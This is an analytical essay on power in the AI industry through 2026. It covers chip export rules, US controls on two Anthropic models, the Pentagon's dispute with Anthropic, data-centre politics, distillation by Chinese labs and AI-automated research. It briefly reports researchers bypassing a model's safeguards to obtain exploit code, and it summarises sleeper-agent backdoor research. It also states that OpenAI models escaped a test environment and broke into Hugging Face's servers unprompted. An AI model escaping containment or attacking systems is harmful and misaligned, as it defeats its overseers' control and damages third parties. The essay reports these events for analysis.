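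The Trump administration has mostly loosened the rules on chip exports. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule limiting AI exports to much of the world. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 in return for 25%. Taking a share of these sales gives the government a financial reason to allow more of them, regardless of the security risks.

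### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix security flaws.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to turn the models off for everyone because it had no quick way to check users' nationality. Its older models stayed available. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*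 (2026) points out that the ban also cut off people defending computer networks in allied countries.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

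Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Axios reported. The warning was probably sincere, because although Amazon competes with Anthropic, its stake in the company was worth far more than it could have gained by having one model withdrawn. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself, S&P Global reported.

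#### The legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Commerce can send them without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

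Lutnick cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when a product might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, describes how the order stretched both:

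- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only model weights.
- The order counted using a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
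- The rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

The lawyers thought the risk itself had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, but a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

#### What each side conceded

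Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He cited "significant progress" in talks that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described as intense and daily. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable went back on sale the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised Lutnick that it would look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also announced that it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models,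 along with staff and computing power. Anthropic had already been letting government partners test models before release for nearly two years.

Anthropic got its products back when the government dropped the licence requirement, but the government kept the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that nobody has published the exact terms of those promises, and that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for new controls and offers no hearing or appeal.

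### The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI in June to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model.

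Altman told staff in a memo quoted by Tom's Hardware that this was "not our preferred long-term model". The wider release came 13 days later, on 9 July. A White House official then denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", because the company needed no permission (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

The official was legally right. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June lets labs voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it rules out any compulsory licence. But OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the order against Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route, and few companies would refuse a request on those terms.

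### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Their contracts barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without human control). In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans when they wrote the existing laws.

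The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

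Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million over two years, which per year was about 1% of Anthropic's annualised sales at the start of 2026. Hegseth's announcement threatened far more, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. If they had obeyed it literally, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power.

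Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the official handling the talks sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
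|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, on sensitive military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude |
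| Latest step | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in August | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off Claude once the military had installed it. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company, and it based this largely on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech and denied it a fair process. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

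The Washington judges focused on what Anthropic might do before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is technically possible, as Anthropic researchers showed in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). They trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. But any lab could do the same, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had planned to.

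For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin ruled against the wider boycott. The Washington case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to hear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

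### Purchasing, testing and the cloud

Government business is worth more to a lab than the revenue it brings, because it can also lead to security clearances and reassure other customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each. The following month OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to civilian agencies for $1. When the government turned against Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it.

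A large buyer can also set rules through its contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Congress never voted on the clause, but any lab that wants military work must accept it or negotiate an exception, as OpenAI tried to do by adding wording on surveillance.

Testing agreements give officials an early look at a model but don't protect the lab from later action. Anthropic says American and British officials and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. The Commerce Department still pulled the model three days after release.

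Cloud companies could act as another check on the labs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that these companies verify who their largest customers are, report very large training runs and cut off customers who break the rules. California's SB 1047 would have required some of this. The idea suits OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their compute, much better than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, whose parent companies would be checking themselves. It would also give Amazon, Google and Microsoft more information about competitors than they already get as suppliers.

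### Towns that refuse data centres

Local officials control zoning, building permits and often water, so they can stop a project even when the national government wants it. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre reportedly meant for Amazon, and St. Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. In September, Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis when it was about to lose a council vote.

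Developers can sometimes overcome a local refusal by suing. Saline Township in Michigan turned down a data centre campus in September 2025, and the developer sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a lawful use of land. The township settled within weeks rather than pay for a long case, and the site became part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. A small town's ability to block a project may therefore depend as much on its legal budget as on its zoning powers.

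On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures concerning data centres and rejected or restricted development in 40 of them, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026). Some measures banned data centres and others imposed moratoriums. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

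These results don't represent the whole country, because towns that already have an organised opposition are more likely to hold such votes. Developers can also move to a place that wants the tax revenue, but moving causes delays that a lab can't easily make up.

State elections may matter more. Texas has OpenAI's first Stargate campus and another under construction, and it has just elected a Democratic governor and senator who both campaigned on data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, the senator-elect, wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost about $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Neither can end the exemption alone, because that is up to the state legislature. Democrats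 also did well across the country that night, so we can't tell from the Texas results how many votes the issue changed.

#### Who pays for the electricity?

State regulators decide how much of the cost of new power lines and plants a utility can charge to each kind of customer. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on equipment for one data center campus and recovers the money over 20 years, which is $25 million a year before interest. If the campus pays 60% of that and 500,000 households split the other $10 million, each household pays $20 more a year. If the campus closes early, households may also have to cover its remaining share.

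Ohio's regulators addressed this risk in July 2025 by requiring new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Like the labs' contracts with cloud companies, this puts the risk of falling demand on the customer. Voters can also replace regulators. In November 2025 Georgians angry about rising bills removed two of the five members of the state commission that sets electricity rates.

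OpenAI responded to these concerns on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, by pledging to pay the power costs of future campuses that it owns and operates. Limiting the pledge to those campuses leaves out a lot, including the giant campuses in Ohio and Texas that other companies are building for OpenAI and will own. In January OpenAI had made a broader promise that its Stargate sites would not raise their neighbours' electricity prices. Neither promise protects residents in the way a regulator's order does.

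Even a campus that pays its full share can raise other people's electricity bills, because buying from the same regional market when supply is tight raises the price for everybody. A lab can avoid this by adding as much generating capacity as it uses, but gas engines like those planned at the Stargate Frontier campus in Texas raise the complaint about pollution again.

### Protection for the public, or a way to punish companies?

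Supporters of strong state power argue that elected governments, unlike labs, answer to voters. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief for the Pentagon in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, an AFPI lawyer, said that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once it is part of military systems. This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could do so, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. The argument does not explain why the Treasury and the housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude.

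The case for acting quickly on dangerous models is stronger. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and then broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, and nobody had told them to do either. If a government had to wait for a new law or a long hearing, it could not stop a model that was helping people carry out such attacks in the meantime.

Just Security noted that some people suspected the government had singled out Anthropic in June, given the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the absence of similar orders to other labs. OpenAI's delay two weeks later counts against that view, although OpenAI got a request before its launch and Anthropic got a compulsory order after its own. Lutnick also addressed his letters to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and not to Amodei, whom the administration had attacked. The evidence of punishment is much stronger in the Pentagon case,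 where a judge examined the government's own documents and found that it wanted to make an example of the company.

Trade associations that represent Anthropic's competitors supported Anthropic in court, probably because officials could use the same powers against any of them. Anthropic now argues that the Washington ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Officials can also use their powers to favour a company. If an official can lift a control privately, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the official did it to help a friend or because the lab had fixed a problem.

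In August five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and how a company could challenge a decision. They also asked it to work with Congress on a permanent law. They warned that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and pointed out that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. Anthropic also wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent process.

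Such a law would be of little use to a lab without a fast appeal. The June controls lasted 18 days, while the Washington court took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's designation, even after agreeing to speed up the case.

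## Can anyone outside the leading labs catch up?

No company founded since xAI in 2023 has joined the five leading labs, although several Chinese developers trail them by only some months. One common argument holds that newcomers' chances are getting worse, because each advantage of a leading lab helps it gain the others:

1. Researchers want to work where they can get the most compute.
2. Good researchers with plenty of compute build better models, which bring in more revenue.
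3. The lab spends the revenue on more compute, and on lobbying that may win it contracts, permits and favourable rules.
4. The extra compute attracts more researchers, and the cycle starts again.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a strategy game about AI in which teams representing governments and companies tried to accumulate researchers, compute and data. The game's designers wrote the rules, so this is weak evidence about real companies. Even in the game, several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time.

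### How strong is each link?

Compute helps labs recruit researchers but not keep them. Professors have joined labs to get chips, and Meta promised recruits more chips than any competitor. Yet Google DeepMind, which probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, lost some of its best-known researchers to Anthropic in 2026.

The link between better models and revenue is much stronger. Anthropic began 2026 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. By May its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $47 billion, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. So the lab with the most compute doesn't always earn the most revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual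 rate in early 2026. He also noted that fierce competition from open-source models holds prices down.

Labs can fund compute from current revenue or by borrowing on the expectation of future revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion that investors then lent for it. Suppliers made the loans safer. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed portion pays 8.5%, a difference of $275 million a year on $10 billion. Part of that difference arises because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. A newcomer without a supplier's guarantee would pay at least the higher rate, if it could borrow at all.

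The evidence that revenue buys political power is the weakest. Anthropic's sales did not protect it from the Pentagon or the Commerce Department, and the industry's largest election network lost all its competitive races in November. Political access can also come from personal wealth, as it did for Elon Musk, who donated to campaigns while xAI had little revenue.

### xAI and the start-ups of former lab leaders

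xAI reached the frontier in about two years. In 2024 it installed its first 100,000 H100s in Memphis in about four months, and in July 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked its Grok 4 model first. It had no successful product to pay for this. Investors put up the money largely because they trusted Musk, so a founder with enough wealth and reputation can skip the slow part of the cycle.

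But xAI did not gain customers on nearly the same scale. In 2026 its owner, SpaceX, rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, initially for more than twice as much a year as Anthropic had spent on cloud computing in 2025. SpaceX may have wanted the income before its share offering, and it was adding newer chips at Colossus 2. Still, it would probably not have given up so many chips if xAI had more customers than it could serve. The chips went to the competitor whose sales were growing fastest, as the argument predicts.

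Former leaders of the big labs have founded companies with the opposite mix, plenty of experience and much less compute:

| Company | Founders came from | Money raised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (2022) | DeepMind and elsewhere | About $1.5 billion | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
| Mistral (2023) | DeepMind and Meta | €1.7 billion in its September 2025 round | Became Europe's best-known developer, but its models trail the leaders' |
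| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI and elsewhere | About $3 billion by April 2025 | Released no product in its first year; a co-founder left for Meta |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | OpenAI | $2 billion in its first round | Its first product let customers adapt other developers' open models; several founders left |

These sums are large for young companies but small by the standards of the frontier labs. At $2 an hour for each H100, $2 billion would rent about 114,000 of them for a year, a tenth of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, with nothing left for salaries.

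Anthropic is the one start-up of this kind that caught up, and it began when that was far cheaper. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the leading model of the previous year, with about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 0.3% of California's threshold for a frontier model. Anthropic also found rich backers in 2023, when Amazon and Google both wanted to counter Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. All three hyperscalers that a start-up might approach today already own a leading lab or have a large stake in one.

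### Chinese developers

Chinese developers are the best evidence that a lab can stay close to the leaders without matching their chips. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and wrote that May that open models like DeepSeek's were "not too far behind in quality". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China 15%, although its data covered only 10% to 20% of the total.

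Efficient design accounts for part of this. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, so it needs much less computing than a model of that size normally would. Followers also save the cost of finding out what works. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning at length before replying. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. It published R1's weights so that others could run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek therefore needed fewer chips to reach users, but it earns nothing when others run the model themselves.

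DeepSeek hired its researchers without competing for the people Meta and OpenAI were trying to hire. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of them had studied and worked only in China. Chips were harder to get. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the chip embargo was.

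#### How much do they owe to American models?

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

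Even people who accept the accusations disagree about how much distillation has contributed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

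Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. If each ran to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would total 750 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 20,000 times as many, so distillation can't have replaced the basic training. It may still have mattered a great deal in later training, because labs use far less data to teach a model to reason or write software, and good examples are expensive to produce. MiniMax, to which Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges, may have gained much more from distillation. Anthropic could count only exchanges with its own models, and only from accounts it detected.

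A developer that relies on distillation needs a better model to copy, so it can follow the leaders closely but will struggle to pass them. It would also fall further behind if the leading labs kept their best models for internal use.

### Universities and public computing

Universities invented much of modern AI but can no longer train its leading models. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the private sector's share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) and found that they typically had one to eight AI chips to work with.

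Researchers have also moved to industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. A student who wants to work on the largest models has little reason to stay in academia.

Governments have tried to fill some of the gap:

| Programme | What it supplies | Compared with Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 |
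|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Mainly Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 chips about as fast as an H100 | 0.5% |
| EU AI Factories | Time on shared supercomputers; the largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 similar chips | 2% for JUPITER |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Time on government machines, plus cloud credits and tools donated by companies | No single machine to compare |

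If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, Isambard-AI would need about 18 months to reach California's threshold and JUPITER about four months. But both machines serve many projects at once, whereas a lab can give most of a cluster to a single training run.

All three governments plan to do more. Britain wants to increase its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, to about 110,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what xAI had at the end of 2025. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at a national laboratory near Chicago. It would be nearly as powerful as Colossus 1, but the department plans to use it for science in general, from materials to medicine.

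Public machines are more useful for checking the labs' work than for competing with them. A few hundred chips are enough to run an open-weight model, test its safeguards and examine how it works inside. But researchers can study only the models that developers choose to release, and the best of these now come from China.

### When AI does the research

Researchers have bargaining power because a lab can't replace them by buying more chips. If AI could do their job, a lab could turn compute into research directly. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI improves itself and only compute limits the pace. In August 2026, Anthropic already had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The company had about 5,300 employees.

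#### How Anthropic measured Claude's share

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. AI "leads" at AL4, doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at AL5.

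According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

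The obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude's work, and both copies may have the same blind spots. For example, they may overlook an unrecorded conversation in which a researcher decided that a task was worth doing. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, says outside verification would require a common method across labs and tests of the grading model by third parties or with another company's model. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because a small improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once. The figure also doesn't measure speed, since AI could lead a quarter of the tasks without making the whole project much faster.

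Staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure how fast its models were improving. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

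When METR included models from every developer, it found a rate of only 1.4 times the old one. Anthropic may have pulled ahead, or its earlier models may have scored below their true ability. If Anthropic doubled its pace while a rival six months behind kept to the old one, after a year the rival would be behind by 18 months of work at the old pace. In practice, rivals also use AI for research, including models they rent from the leaders, so the gap should grow more slowly.

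#### Can compute replace researchers?

If AI makes coding instant but speeds up nothing else, a researcher who spends half her time coding can at most double her output. Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that Anthropic's enormous growth in code reflects easier coding, which lets staff test more ideas but doesn't make each idea more likely to work. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

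Economists ask how easily a lab can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from this equation for how fast a lab's methods improve:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the lab's methods, K is its research compute, and L is the research work done by people or AI. F combines K and L into research effort, and θ is a constant. φ is below 1 if good ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

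The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how F combines its two inputs. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back progress. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as wages and chip prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Two versions of the model gave opposite answers:

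- Counting raw compute, σ was 2.58. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a lab would use about six times as much compute per researcher.
- Counting how many near-frontier experiments a lab could afford, σ was about zero. Experiments get more expensive as models grow, and extra researchers achieve nothing without more of them.

The authors had only 27 observations and no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, and warned that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

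If the first answer is closer to the truth, a lab with clever staff or good AI agents can compensate for having few chips, which would help DeepSeek. The leader's progress could also become self-reinforcing without new chips if φ and λ add up to more than 1. If the second answer is closer, AI researchers would soon run short of experiments to learn from, and the lab with the most chips would keep its lead.

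*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible limits: data, compute for training, and any research tasks that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better AI reduces the need for people: each chip does more research, and fewer tasks require a human. But its model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, the limits that would most favour the big labs.

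Anthropic has better evidence, but outsiders can't see it. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks was redacted. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

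Even partly automated research would weaken employees' threat to quit and give more influence to the people who allocate chips. KSL reported that in one week of July, Anthropic devoted 6% of its AI research compute to safety, and 12% of the compute used for AI-led research. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

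Automating AI research could also help an outsider that has chips but lacks experienced staff. Amazon and Microsoft are the most likely candidates. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they give their own model teams, but thinks it could be a lot. They would still need a model good enough to do the research, and a leading lab might refuse to sell them its best one.

### What could weaken the leaders?

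The cost of matching a given model falls quickly as methods and chips improve. At the rental price and speed assumed above, repeating GPT-3's training run would now cost less than $500,000. Caputo (2025) predicted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many more companies could build frontier models if labs stopped gaining much from larger basic training runs. DeepSeek's quick release of a rival to o1 supported this prediction. But reasoning models also need a lot of compute, both to train and to run, and nearly two years later the same few companies lead.

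The leading labs probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest already has other uses, such as choosing advertisements, and renting what remains has become more expensive. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much.

If demand fell, the leaders' long contracts would put them at a disadvantage. A lab that had agreed to pay $2 an hour for chips would still pay that if the market price dropped to $1, while a newcomer could get twice as much compute for the same money.

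Investors have become more nervous. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. So far the fall has probably hurt newcomers more than the leading labs, since newcomers have no revenue to keep them going until the market recovers. Anthropic still completed its record share offering that November.

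A longer slump might help newcomers, as the telecoms crash of the early 2000s did. Companies that had borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and internet firms later used the cable cheaply. But fibre laid in 2000 was still useful a decade later, while AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. A start-up would have to buy a failed lab's machines quickly, and the surviving labs could probably outbid it.
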